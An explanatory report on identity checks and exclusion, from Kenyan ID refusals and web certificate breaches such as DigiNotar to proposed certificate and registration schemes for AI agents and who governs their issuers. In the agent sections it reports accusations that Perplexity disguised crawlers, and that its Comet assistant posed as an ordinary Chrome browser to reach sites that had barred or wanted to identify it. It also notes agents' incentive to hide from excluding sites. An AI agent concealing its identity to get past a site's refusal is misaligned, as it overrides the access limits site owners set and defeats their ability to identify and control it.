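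Kenya has also refused identity cards to citizens because of accurate fingerprint matches. In the 1990s and 2000s, drought drove some Kenyan Somali families to register at refugee camps to get food, and officials took their fingerprints. When the children turned 18 and applied for a Kenyan identity card, a search found them in the refugee database, and officials turned them down as foreigners on the mistaken assumption that nobody in that database could be Kenyan. A rights group and three other petitioners sued over this "double registration", and the High Court of Kenya decided the case in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025).

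### Britain's abandoned digital ID

In September 2025 Keir Starmer, then the UK's prime minister, announced a digital ID that everyone would need by 2029 to prove their right to work. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the government later dropped the compulsory element. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Dunlop and Rutter say ministers recast the plan as a voluntary way to reach public services. They argue that nobody had explained why employers who already ignored paper checks would carry out digital ones, and that an ID available only through an app would have been expensive to make inclusive. Andy Burnham cancelled the scheme when he succeeded Starmer in July 2026. PoliticsHome reports that the government had spent £15 million on it, out of an officially estimated £1.8 billion.

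The checks that the ID was meant to serve continue without it. Employers must still confirm every new worker's right to work, and the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) counts 275 private firms that offer this and similar checks. One Login, a single account for government websites, also remains in place, according to Biometric Update's *UK gov't proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans*.

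The auditors' report contains examples of all three kinds of exclusion. Enrolling for a digital identity typically requires a phone that can read a passport's chip and record a short video, which leaves out people with an old phone or no passport. Government departments hold inconsistent records of the same person, so someone who has proved who she is may still not match her own file. People with a digital identity from a certified provider cannot use it to vote at a polling station. Checks can do serious harm even in a country without a national ID. In Britain's Windrush scandal, which broke in 2018, people who had come from the Caribbean as children and lived legally in the country for decades lost jobs and homes because they couldn't document their status.

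### How websites admit or block agents

Websites have long used their own checks to keep out automated visitors. The best known is the CAPTCHA, which requires visitors to read distorted letters or pick out photographs of buses. CAPTCHAs also shut out blind people, and the audio versions that followed were hard to use as well. Some of these people now have good reason to use an AI agent. WebAIM, a US non-profit that promotes accessible websites, found detectable accessibility errors on 94.8% of a million home pages in 2025. An agent can find and press the right button for a user who cannot see it, even if the buttons have no labels, but it looks like the automated visitors that CAPTCHAs were meant to stop.

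Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent prove who runs it. The developer publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain, where sites can look it up, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up a working group on the proposal in 2025. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for about a fifth of all websites, checks these signatures, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon's cloud business offers signing to customers who run agents on its browser service.

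A small developer can sign an agent's requests for little more than the price of a domain name. Getting them accepted is harder, because a valid signature proves only which domain sent a request. Site owners still have to decide whether to let the agent in, and most will rely on a list kept by a company such as Cloudflare, which developers must apply to join. Large developers can also negotiate with sites directly. In September 2025 OpenAI announced arrangements with Etsy and Shopify that let people buy through ChatGPT, but a student who has built an agent for her blind brother cannot make such deals.

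An agent on a list of approved bots can also be removed from it. In August 2025 Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots and accused it of disguising its crawlers to reach sites that had barred them. Perplexity answered that Cloudflare had mistaken requests made for individual users for mass crawling, and had blamed it for another company's traffic. Whichever account is right, the decision affected people who had only asked a question, at every site that relied on the list.

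### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Three months later Amazon sued Perplexity over its browser, Comet, which includes an optional assistant that can shop for the user. Rijo (2026) describes how it works in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others stated in a brief to the court that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

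Amazon complained that Comet presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. It wanted outside agents to identify themselves and respect a site's decision to turn them away. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting for a user has the user's permission to be there. According to Law360, it also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and show users more ads. Amazon cannot bar Comet's assistant unless it can tell it apart from a human shopper, so an agent that identifies itself makes its own exclusion easier. That gives agents a reason to hide from sites whose policies exclude them, which undermines schemes such as Web Bot Auth.

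In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order within days and overturned it on 4 August. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. The appeals judges held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person", so the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. According to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. The case then went back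 to the district court.

*Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's briefing on the case, calls the decision an early and influential guide for retailers. The decision is narrow, though, because the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and a footnote preserves Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, which he published on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. He also sees a case for Amazon, which had made its wishes clear and needs some power to block hostile traffic.

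The ruling does not require Amazon to serve an agent. Amazon can still try to detect and block the assistant, or close the accounts of customers who use it. Someone who depends on an agent to shop therefore has no right to be served, and may carry legal risk that used to fall on the agent's developer.

### Who loses when a site refuses an agent

When a service refuses an agent, the harm falls on the person who sent it, and how much it hurts depends on whether she can manage without the agent. A shopper with good eyesight and steady hands can order batteries from the site herself, but a blind customer facing unlabelled buttons may have no other way to buy them. If services begin to demand that every agent trace back to a verified person, adults without recognised ID, whom some services already turn away, would lose the use of agents too. This would affect a Ugandan who cannot get a SIM card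 because she has no national ID.

Agent identity systems also fail to enrol some people. An agent can generate its own cryptographic key in a moment, without waiting at a registration office, but other systems will recognise it only if it is on a list that someone maintains. The people most likely to be missing from that list are small developers, their users, and people without identity documents who have agents act for them.

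Wrong data is less of a problem for developers, who can correct a published key in minutes without visiting an office. It is still a problem for principals, the people agents act for. If agent codes are attached to a population register, mistakes in the register carry over, so a Kenyan whom officials have wrongly registered as a refugee could not get a code until officials corrected the file.

Refusal at the moment of use is a worse problem for agents than for people, even though software has no equivalent of an unreadable fingerprint. An agent faces many more checks than a person collecting rations. Suppose an agent from an unknown developer has to visit five sites to plan a trip, and one site in five refuses such agents. The chance that at least one turns it away is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. These refusals are also more concentrated than those in Jharkhand. A site that rejects a developer's agent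 does so every time, for every customer of that developer, whereas a worn finger sometimes scans. The user has no clerk to persuade and may not learn why the task failed.

Andhra Pradesh paid people who failed the new check, and sites could take a similar approach to agents they don't recognise. They could give those agents slower access, or hand the task back to the user at the step that needs approval. Slower access would help disabled users more, because handing the task back returns them to the page they couldn't use.

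## How certificate issuers fail and how public logs expose them

Certificate systems more often fail by accepting an impostor than by rejecting a genuine holder, the way a ration shop does when it turns away a woman with worn fingertips. When an impostor is accepted, the person at risk usually notices nothing. Websites have had this problem since the 1990s, and engineers designing certificates for AI agents are copying much of the web's system.

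### How a browser checks a certificate

When someone opens example.org, the site's server sends the browser its certificate. Most certificate authorities keep their main key, the root key, offline and use it only to certify a second key, called the intermediate, which signs certificates for sites. The server therefore sends the intermediate's certificate too. The browser then makes four checks:

1. The site's certificate contains the name example.org, and today falls between its start and end dates.
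2. The signature on the site's certificate matches the public key in the intermediate's certificate.
3. The signature on the intermediate's certificate matches a root key in the browser's root store, its list of trusted authorities.
4. The server can sign fresh data from this connection with the private key that belongs to the certificate.

Browsers may also check whether the issuer has cancelled the certificate, and most now require evidence that it appears in public logs.

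Browsers don't check whether a certificate came from the issuer that the site's owner chose. If the owner of example.org buys a certificate from an authority in Utah and a stranger obtains one for the same name from an authority in Taipei, browsers accept both. This lets owners change issuers without telling anyone, but it also lets any authority on the browser's trusted list vouch for any site.

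Two existing controls narrow the gap a little. A domain owner can publish a DNS record that lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. Authorities check this record before they sign, but browsers don't, so an intruder who controls an authority's signing system can ignore it. An authority's certificate can also carry name constraints, a field that limits the authority to issuing for certain names, such as those ending in .nl. Browsers enforce this limit, but most public authorities sell worldwide and their certificates don't include the field.

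### The risk from the weakest issuer

Suppose a root store lists n authorities, and each has a chance p per year of a break-in that lets an intruder sign certificates. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that no authority is broken into that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is broken into is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 authorities and p = 0.5%, this is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Every site would therefore be exposed in roughly two years out of five, even though each authority would suffer a break-in only about once in 200 years.

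A site owner can do little about this. Moving to an authority with perfect security removes one risk out of 100, which lowers the total from 39.4% to 39.1%. Removing half the authorities from the list would lower it to 22%, but only browser and operating system makers can do that. Halving the risk at each authority would have about the same effect, but that is up to the authorities alone.

The 0.5% figure is only illustrative. *Another CA Fails the Turing Test?*, a post on the certificate industry blog Unmitigated Risk, estimates that browser makers withdraw trust from an authority about every 1.25 years. That count includes authorities that broke rules without any known attack, and the post describes certificates used for interception as far rarer. Break-ins are also not fully independent, because an attacker who succeeds at one authority may try the same methods at the next. Failures can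 therefore come in clusters, with quiet years between them.

### Comodo and DigiNotar

In March 2011 an intruder took over the account of a company that approved certificate requests for Comodo, a large certificate authority. The intruder obtained nine certificates for domains that included those of Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo soon noticed and cancelled them.

Three months later an intruder entered DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that also supplied certificates to many of the Dutch government's online services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the investigation by the security company Fox-IT, describes a company with strong physical protection. Staff needed a door card, a hand scan and a PIN to reach the servers that issued certificates. The signing keys sat in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request, and an employee had to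 activate each key with a smartcard. The servers had no direct internet connection.

On 17 June 2011 an intruder, whom Fox-IT did not identify, broke into two of DigiNotar's public web servers, at least one of them through a known flaw in its software. The intruder then logged in to a database on the office network, probably with a password stored on a web server, and by 1 July had built a tunnel through the compromised machines into the protected part of the network. All the servers that issued certificates belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's login gave access to all of them. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), describes the administrator's password as easy to crack.

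The intruder began trying to issue certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July, without having to steal a signing key. Some keys were always active because the software regularly used them to sign lists of cancelled certificates, and the server could use an active key to sign anything.

DigiNotar had an automated test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff repaired it on 19 July, it immediately found certificates that nobody had ordered. The intruder created another 124 the next day. By 27 July DigiNotar had cancelled 332 certificates and called in an outside security firm, and its staff believed they had contained the break-in.

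They had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which covers Gmail and every other Google address of that form. In August someone used it to intercept the traffic of Google users in Iran. Fox-IT thinks the attacker probably planted false entries in the servers that translate domain names into network addresses, so that a browser opening Gmail connected to the attacker's machine. That machine presented the DigiNotar certificate, which passed every check in the list above. The attacker could then read messages and collect passwords.

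On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was blocking the site. The certificate his browser received had failed an extra check that Google had built into Chrome. This check made the comparison that the ordinary procedure lacked, but only for Google's own sites and only in Chrome.

DigiNotar's records show roughly how many people the attack reached. Browsers that received the certificate checked with a DigiNotar server that it was still valid, and the server recorded 654,313 requests from 298,140 network addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues call this a very rough guide to the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some older browsers didn't make this check.

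The Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped trusting DigiNotar by 3 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. A script on one of DigiNotar's servers contained a phrase that the Comodo intruder had also left behind. Fox-IT found evidence pointing to a perpetrator in Iran but published no name.

### Why DigiNotar's logs could not settle what else the intruder had issued

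To repair the damage, Fox-IT needed a complete list of the certificates the intruder had signed. DigiNotar kept these records in log files and databases on the issuing servers, which the intruder fully controlled. The intruder had deleted some of the records. Investigators could tell because the logs contained more rogue certificates than the databases did.

The 531 known rogue certificates are therefore a minimum. Investigators recognised them by their odd names, which included the CIA, Skype and several rival authorities, and a rogue certificate for an ordinary Dutch shop would not have stood out. Fox-IT recovered 332 of the 531 from the databases and got one from the Gmail user's post. The other 198 were known only from a log that gave the name on each certificate but not the serial number, which an authority needs to cancel it.

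A suspicious entry in a log like this is evidence that something happened, but an intruder may also leave no trace. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that this intruder could have backed up the databases and logs, issued certificates, and then restored the backup. The software may also have been able to give a new certificate the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, so even certificates that appeared older than the break-in were suspect.

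A record kept somewhere else would have helped. If DigiNotar had noted on paper when staff inserted and removed the smartcards, it could have ruled out misuse of the keys that were inactive during the break-in. Fox-IT could rule out misuse of only one of DigiNotar's certificate authorities, which served retail card payments, because its smartcard had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. The investigators advised companies like DigiNotar to keep logs on a separate machine that accepts data but can't send any back. That would have preserved the evidence, but DigiNotar would still have controlled it, and the public learned of the break-in from a Gmail user nearly six weeks after the company discovered it.

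### How Certificate Transparency works

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers proposed after the DigiNotar breach, records certificates in logs that anyone can read. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that the system is meant to detect wrongly issued certificates, not to prevent them.

Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a preliminary version to public logs run by several independent organisations. Each log operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, a promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually a day. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate. Many browsers reject certificates that lack timestamps from at least two logs.

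The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without someone being able to prove it. This works because the log is stored as a Merkle tree, which is built from fingerprints like those used in signatures. A fingerprint changes completely if the data changes at all. In a log of eight certificates with fingerprints a to h, the software joins the fingerprints in pairs and computes a new one for each pair, giving ab, cd, ef and gh. It does the same with those to get abcd and efgh, and once more to get a single fingerprint for the whole tree, called the root hash, which the operator signs.

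To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator has to supply only the fingerprints d, ab and efgh, which are called an inclusion proof. The person checking computes c from the certificate, combines it with d to get cd, combines that with ab to get abcd, and combines that with efgh. If the result equals the signed root hash, the certificate is in the log. The proof stays short as the log grows, because each doubling adds only one fingerprint. A log of a billion certificates needs a proof of about 30 fingerprints.

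A consistency proof is a similar short list of fingerprints showing that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. An operator who deleted an entry could not produce this proof. A dishonest operator could still keep two trees and show one to browsers and the other to site owners, so people who watch the logs need to compare the root hashes they receive.

The proofs show only that a certificate is in the log, not that the right person asked for it. Only the owner of a name knows whether the request was legitimate, so owners need monitors, programs that read every new entry and report those that contain the owner's names.

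If modern browsers had been in use in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the Google certificate in a public log before Gmail users' browsers would accept it. Google could have found it within a day or so of 10 July instead of 49 days later. Investigators could also have used the logs as an outside list, with serial numbers, of every DigiNotar certificate that those browsers would accept. All of this depends on the domain owner watching the logs and on the user's software refusing unlogged certificates.

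### Certificates for 1.1.1.1

Both conditions failed in a case that came to light in September 2025. 1.1.1.1 is the address of a Cloudflare service that translates domain names into network addresses. Devices that encrypt their requests to the service connect by number, so its certificate contains the number as well as a name. An impostor with a certificate for 1.1.1.1 and control of the network could see which sites someone looks up and send that person to fake ones.

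On 3 September, Zhang (2025) reported in *Incident Report*, posted to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that a Croatian authority called Fina had issued certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's request. Cloudflare found twelve, the first from February 2024. Fina's own account, Perincic's *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, lists thirteen because it includes one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Fina's staff had entered other companies' addresses while testing the live issuing system. Fina's rules didn't specify what a test certificate could contain, and its internal audits concentrated on certificates that customers had ordered.

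Fina reported that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare could not verify this, but found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. The danger was also limited because Google, Apple and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

The logs worked as intended. The certificates were in public logs, and the first had been there for about eighteen months. Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice them, since it runs its own log and a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates, but by its own account it "failed three times". The monitor did not send alerts for certificates that contained network addresses instead of domain names. Cloudflare owns too many names for its staff to review every alert by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned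 them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare staff also misjudged two private reports, on 2 and 3 September, before a colleague picked up the one on the mailing list. Within about a day and a half, readers of Zhang's post had listed other Fina certificates, for private network addresses and for names containing spaces. Public authorities may not issue either kind.

The discovery also depended on Fina having logged the certificates. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require timestamps proving that a certificate was logged, so they would have accepted an unlogged one too. Cloudflare called the detection lucky and wants these programs to require proof of logging, as browsers do.

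### Proposals for agent certificates

*Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026) cites a March 2026 industry survey in which 16% of enterprises gave certificates to agents. No agreed standard covers these certificates, but several people have submitted designs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

Anyone can post a draft on the IETF's site, and each version expires after six months, so a draft's presence there is no sign of approval. Sharif's draft is an individual submission by one author from a small security company. The IETF's page for its first version lists no publication stream, so no group had taken it up. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes another design and is labelled an independent submission. Its April version was due to expire on 15 October. Neither design is a standard, although one of them has a working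 service behind it.

Sharif's design gives each company its own authority, which certifies only that company's agents. An agent's name begins with the company's domain, and the authority must confirm that this domain is its own before it signs. An intruder in the authority could skip that step, so the stronger protection is a check by the relying party. Each company publishes a trust bundle, a file containing its authority's keys. A hotel that receives a request from a bank's agent checks the certificate against the bank's bundle, so a break-in at an airline's authority doesn't help anyone pose as the bank.

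Companies that run their own certificate authorities may well do it worse than specialists do. But even if each authority had a 5% chance of a break-in every year, ten times the earlier figure, a bank that relied only on its own would face that 5% risk instead of the 39% risk from everyone's.

The design has two weaknesses. First, the bundle is available over an ordinary web connection, so an attacker with a rogue web certificate for the bank's domain could supply a false bundle. Sharif tries to prevent this by requiring companies to exchange bundles in advance through channels they have already secured, but then a hotel can't deal with an agent from a company it hasn't exchanged bundles with. Second, a single root authority certifies the companies' authorities. If a bundle contained the root's key instead of the company's own, any company under that root could issue certificates in another's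 name, because Sharif's certificate format doesn't require name constraints. He treats a break-in at the root as out of scope.

Sharif requires the authority to submit every certificate to at least one log and receive a signed timestamp before issuing the certificate. Relying parties must reject certificates without this timestamp. The log's operator must be independent of the authorities, a separation that DigiNotar lacked. One part of the draft recommends that companies monitor the logs for certificates they did not authorise, but another part requires it.

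**The Agent Name Service** builds on existing domain names. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), had agents check each other's certificates against a trusted authority, much as browsers do. In the second version, a registrar checks that an applicant controls a domain, usually by asking them to place a code there. The agent then gets an ordinary web certificate for the domain and a second certificate, from a private authority, that covers both the domain and the version number of the agent's software. A developer who changes the software has to register a new version.

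Courtney and colleagues let the party checking an agent choose among three levels of assurance:

| Level | What the client checks | Effect of a rogue web certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Ordinary certificate | The client accepts it if any trusted authority signed it |
| Silver | Certificate, plus a fingerprint that the domain's owner publishes in the domain name system | The fingerprint doesn't match, so the client rejects it |
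| Gold | Everything in Silver, plus the registration's entry in a public log | The client rejects it, and the log gives outsiders a history to check |

At the Bronze level, any web authority can vouch for any agent's domain. At the Silver level, the domain's owner decides which certificate is valid by publishing its fingerprint in the domain name system. An attacker who can forge answers from that system, as the attacker in Iran probably did, can also forge the fingerprint if it is unsigned. Owners can prevent this by signing their domain records, but most .com domains are still unsigned.

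The private certificates may again leave security dependent on the weakest issuer. Courtney and colleagues expect many competing registrars, and plan for client software to download the root certificates of all that comply with the rules. A client that relied on this list alone would accept any registrar's certificate for any agent. With 20 registrars and a 0.5% yearly risk at each, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 9.5%. The web's risk rose to 39% as issuers were added.

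The registrar records each registration, update and cancellation in a Merkle tree log like those for web certificates, but each registrar may use its own log. GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names and the employer of one of the draft's authors, already offers the service. According to its *ANS Developer Documentation*, the service has a production address and activates an agent once its log entry exists. The record that GoDaddy publishes for each agent points to a log at GoDaddy's address. Outsiders who keep old root hashes could prove that a registrar had rewritten its log. But an intruder who signed certificates without going through registration would leave no log entry. Gold-level clients would notice the missing entry, but Bronze clients would not look for it.

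### How these failures carry over to agents

AI agents also face the weakest-issuer problem. An agent booking a hotel checks the hotel's certificate against the same kind of list that a browser uses, so a break-in at any authority on the list endangers the agent as much as it would a person. Giving each company its own authority, as in Sharif's draft, would reduce the problem when identifying the agents themselves, but only between companies that have already exchanged keys. If many agent registrars appear and clients accept all of them for every name, the problem will affect agents' own names as well as the sites they visit.

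Public logs should make it easier to find out what an intruder has issued. The web got them only after the DigiNotar breach, whereas Sharif's first draft already required them, and the Agent Name Service added one in its second version, within a year of the original proposal. Short certificate lifetimes also help. The rogue Google certificate was valid for two years, and the attack on Gmail users began after the intruder's last trace on DigiNotar's network. Sharif's certificates last an hour by default, so a stolen batch would have expired before that attack started, and the intruder would have needed continuing access to make more. The Agent Name Service is weaker on this point because the industry's limits on web certificate lifetimes don't apply to its private certificates.

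AI agents make the problem of unwatched logs worse. Under Sharif's draft, an agent renews its hourly certificate every 30 minutes, so a company that keeps 4,000 agents running would add 192,000 entries to the logs each day. The company can have software match these entries against its own list of certificates, but DigiNotar had such a test and it was broken when the company most needed it. Cloudflare missed twelve entries in eighteen months despite having its own log and monitor, and small developers are unlikely to do better.

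Agents are also less likely to benefit from other people's vigilance. Browsers require proof that a certificate was logged, but most of the programming libraries that agents use to contact services don't, so an agent may accept a certificate that Chrome would refuse. The Google certificate became public because a man in Iran asked on a forum about a warning he found strange. An agent that gets the same warning will probably record an error and try another route, and the attack will go on unless the agent's operator has arranged for someone to read those errors.

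## Who decides which issuers are trusted

Public logs can show that a certificate authority has issued a bad certificate, but somebody then has to decide whether to keep trusting that authority. On the web, the companies that make browsers and operating systems decide. Their power comes from their software rather than from any law. The software holds the list of trusted authorities, and most visitors to a site whose issuer is not on the list see a full-page warning.

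### How browser makers came to govern issuers

When Netscape added encryption to its browser in the mid-1990s, it had to include some issuers' public keys and had few published rules for choosing them. Microsoft began requiring outside audits of issuers in the early 2000s, and Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's list, published a formal policy in 2005. That year, issuers and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum, whose common rules, the Baseline Requirements, took effect in 2012. Chrome relied on each operating system's list until 2022, when it began moving to Google's own list.

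An issuer that wants to join Mozilla's list submits a written account of its practices and an audit. Mozilla's staff check both, then open the application to public comment. Once the issuer is on the list, an outside auditor examines it every year. The issuer chooses and pays the auditor, and DigiNotar had passed its audits.

An issuer that breaks a rule must publish an incident report that gives the cause, the affected certificates and the repairs it will make. Anyone, including competitors, can question the report. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes how issuers lose trust at this stage. They blame a bug or a missed review without asking why it happened, repeat the mistake, and then fail to make the promised repairs. Some argue during an incident that the rule should change, though they accepted it when they joined.

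### Four removals

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted certificate authorities within days because it had concealed a break-in and could not list the certificates the intruder had issued. Later removals took longer and were mostly for carelessness.

Symantec was one of the world's largest issuers when, in January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' permission. Symantec had let partner companies check applicants on its behalf. In March, Chrome's engineers said their inquiry had grown from 127 doubtful certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated and said only 127 were wrong. Google's figure included every certificate that relied on checks it no longer trusted. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in that company. Chrome rejected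 Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. Mozilla postponed its own final rejection that October because more than 1% of the million most popular sites had still not switched.

Entrust, a Canadian-founded issuer, had no known break-in. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, listed more than six years of late incident reports, broken promises and rule violations, some of them deliberate. Google had given the company two chances to explain itself. Dickson judged the second report better on the surface but found no convincing evidence of change.

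Google gave similar reasons for removing Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) applies the company's policy that an issuer's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it. One of the affected issuer names was 行政院, Taiwan's cabinet, so an American company's decision made Taiwan's government replace its own certificates.

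| Issuer | Cause | Notice | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Concealed break-in, unreliable records | Days | Every certificate had to be replaced at once |
| Symantec, 2017–18 | Partners' checks could not be relied on | 19 months from the first proposal | Existing certificates had to be replaced in two stages |
| Entrust, 2024 | Years of broken rules and promises | Four and a half months | Existing certificates ran until they expired; new ones had to come from elsewhere |
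| Chunghwa and NetLock, 2025 | Broken rules and promises | Two months | As for Entrust |

Public logs made later removals less disruptive. Chrome now accepts a removed issuer's certificate if a log recorded it before the deadline. A Chunghwa customer who renewed on the last permitted day could have used the new certificate for up to 398 days, until September 2026. A dishonest issuer can put a false date on a certificate, as Mozilla found the Chinese issuer WoSign doing in 2016, but it cannot forge an independent log's signed timestamp. In 2011 browsers had no such timestamps to distinguish DigiNotar's old certificates from an intruder's backdated ones, so they had to reject them all.

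An issuer's size also matters. Suppose that 99 authorities each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a break-in and one careless authority has a 5% chance. The chance of at least one break-in is 42%, and removing the careless authority lowers it to 39%. That reduction is the same whether the authority has 100 customers or 10 million, because it can sign for any site either way, but the disruption from removing it grows with its number of customers. Google's test therefore favours large issuers, and Symantec, which in 2015 had issued about 30% of the certificates in use, got far more time than Chunghwa.

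### When the issuer serves a state

DigiNotar sold certificates under its own brand and under the Dutch state's scheme, PKIoverheid. Tax filing, courts, notaries and the national login, DigiD, depended on DigiNotar's certificates. At first, DigiNotar told officials that the intruder had reached only its own-brand certificates. According to Securelist, a security company's blog, browser makers initially blocked only those.

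On 2 September 2011 the investigators at Fox-IT said they could not rule out a breach of the state certificates. The Dutch justice inspectorate's review, *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, gives a daily account of what followed. That night ministers withdrew trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations with the consent of its American owner. They hoped this would stop browser makers from rejecting everything under the state's root key, including certificates from sound issuers. The fear had some basis, because a contributor to Mozilla's bug tracker discussed a proposal to remove the state's root altogether, though he later withdrew some of his assumptions.

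Meanwhile Microsoft was preparing an update for Tuesday 6 September that would make Windows reject all of DigiNotar's certificates. A person who sees a browser warning can telephone the office instead, but two servers that exchange tax records would stop doing so. The crisis committee saw no good statement to make. If it called the certificates safe and Microsoft then blocked them, the public would lose confidence in the government, but calling them unsafe might itself cause damage.

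After the DigiNotar compromise, Dutch officials asked Microsoft to delay its update. Microsoft hesitated because it feared looking slower than firms that had already acted, but on Monday morning it agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for a week. Forstrom (2011), in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*, said publicly that Microsoft had done so at the Dutch government's explicit request. According to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, Microsoft backed out of a joint press release so that nobody would think a state was steering its security decisions.

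The week was too short to replace all the certificates. Lawyers still had about 13,000 to replace, and the government assembled seven teams of specialists to help town councils. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer (2011), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the bar had gone back to exchanging paper with the courts, and some organisations blocked Microsoft's update by hand.

The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* examined how public bodies had managed this risk. According to a summary in the trade magazine Computable, public bodies had not considered that an issuer might become untrustworthy, could not switch to another quickly without endangering essential services, and took months to replace every certificate. The government also did little to check whether issuers in its own scheme followed the rules. No one in the Netherlands supervised the website certificates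 that started the affair. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, explains in its *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* that its powers covered only "qualified" certificates, the type used for legally binding signatures.

In SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* (2013), the law professor Nico van Eijk points out that the delay let possibly compromised exchanges between citizens and government continue, and argues that the takeover and the talks with Microsoft lacked a proper legal basis. The Dutch state had a legitimate reason to ask for a week, because it needed to keep the courts and the tax office running, and an abrupt cut-off might have done more harm. But it got its exception by negotiating privately with a company, which a small foreign business that depended on DigiNotar could hardly have done.

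### The login that other companies declined

The Dutch government depended on an issuer without planning for its failure. Other companies avoided a similar dependence on Microsoft by rejecting its login service, Passport. Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 as a single login for its own sites and everyone else's. By 2005, according to Microsoft (2005), it had more than 250 million active accounts and handled over a billion logins a day, but few outside sites had adopted it. The job site Monster and the auction site eBay had both tried it and left.

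Charging companies for Passport probably didn't help Microsoft, but the service's designers thought the main problem was Microsoft's position between companies and their customers. In *The Laws of Identity*, Cameron (2005) drew seven lessons, which he called laws in the scientific sense of hypotheses that experience can disprove. One holds that only parties with a justifiable place in a relationship should receive identifying information. A bookshop saw no reason for Microsoft to stand between it and its customers, who hadn't asked for that either. Another holds that a universal system must let many providers and technologies work together, since what suits the tax office won't suit a family's private website. ITWriting, a technology blog, similarly attributes the failure of Hailstorm, a related 2001 Microsoft project, largely to mistrust in the industry.

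Many websites have since accepted logins from Google and Facebook, so companies will evidently tolerate an outside login provider if it is free and offered alongside other ways to log in. Kobielus (2004) objected instead that a state with a monopoly over driving licences or passports does not need anyone's approval, so people must accept its identity system whether or not it obeys Cameron's laws. Microsoft Passport failed because eBay could leave, but citizens cannot get their passports from anyone else.

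### Who could govern agent issuers

Several groups could decide which issuers of agent credentials to admit and remove, and some have already begun.

**Payment networks** have money at stake. In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which uses the same kind of signed web request as Web Bot Auth. A developer applies to Visa, which vets the agent and lists its public key in a directory where shops can look it up. Deleting the key would end the approval at every shop that checks the directory. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced six months earlier, also registers agents before they can pay.

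Card networks have long done this kind of work. They set rules for who pays when a purchase is fraudulent, and Mastercard keeps a list of merchants that banks have dropped, which other banks check before accepting a new merchant. But a card network has no obvious role when an agent reads a medical record or files a tax return. Networks may also cut off organisations for reasons other than fraud. In December 2010 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had published secret US diplomatic cables, though no court had ordered them to.

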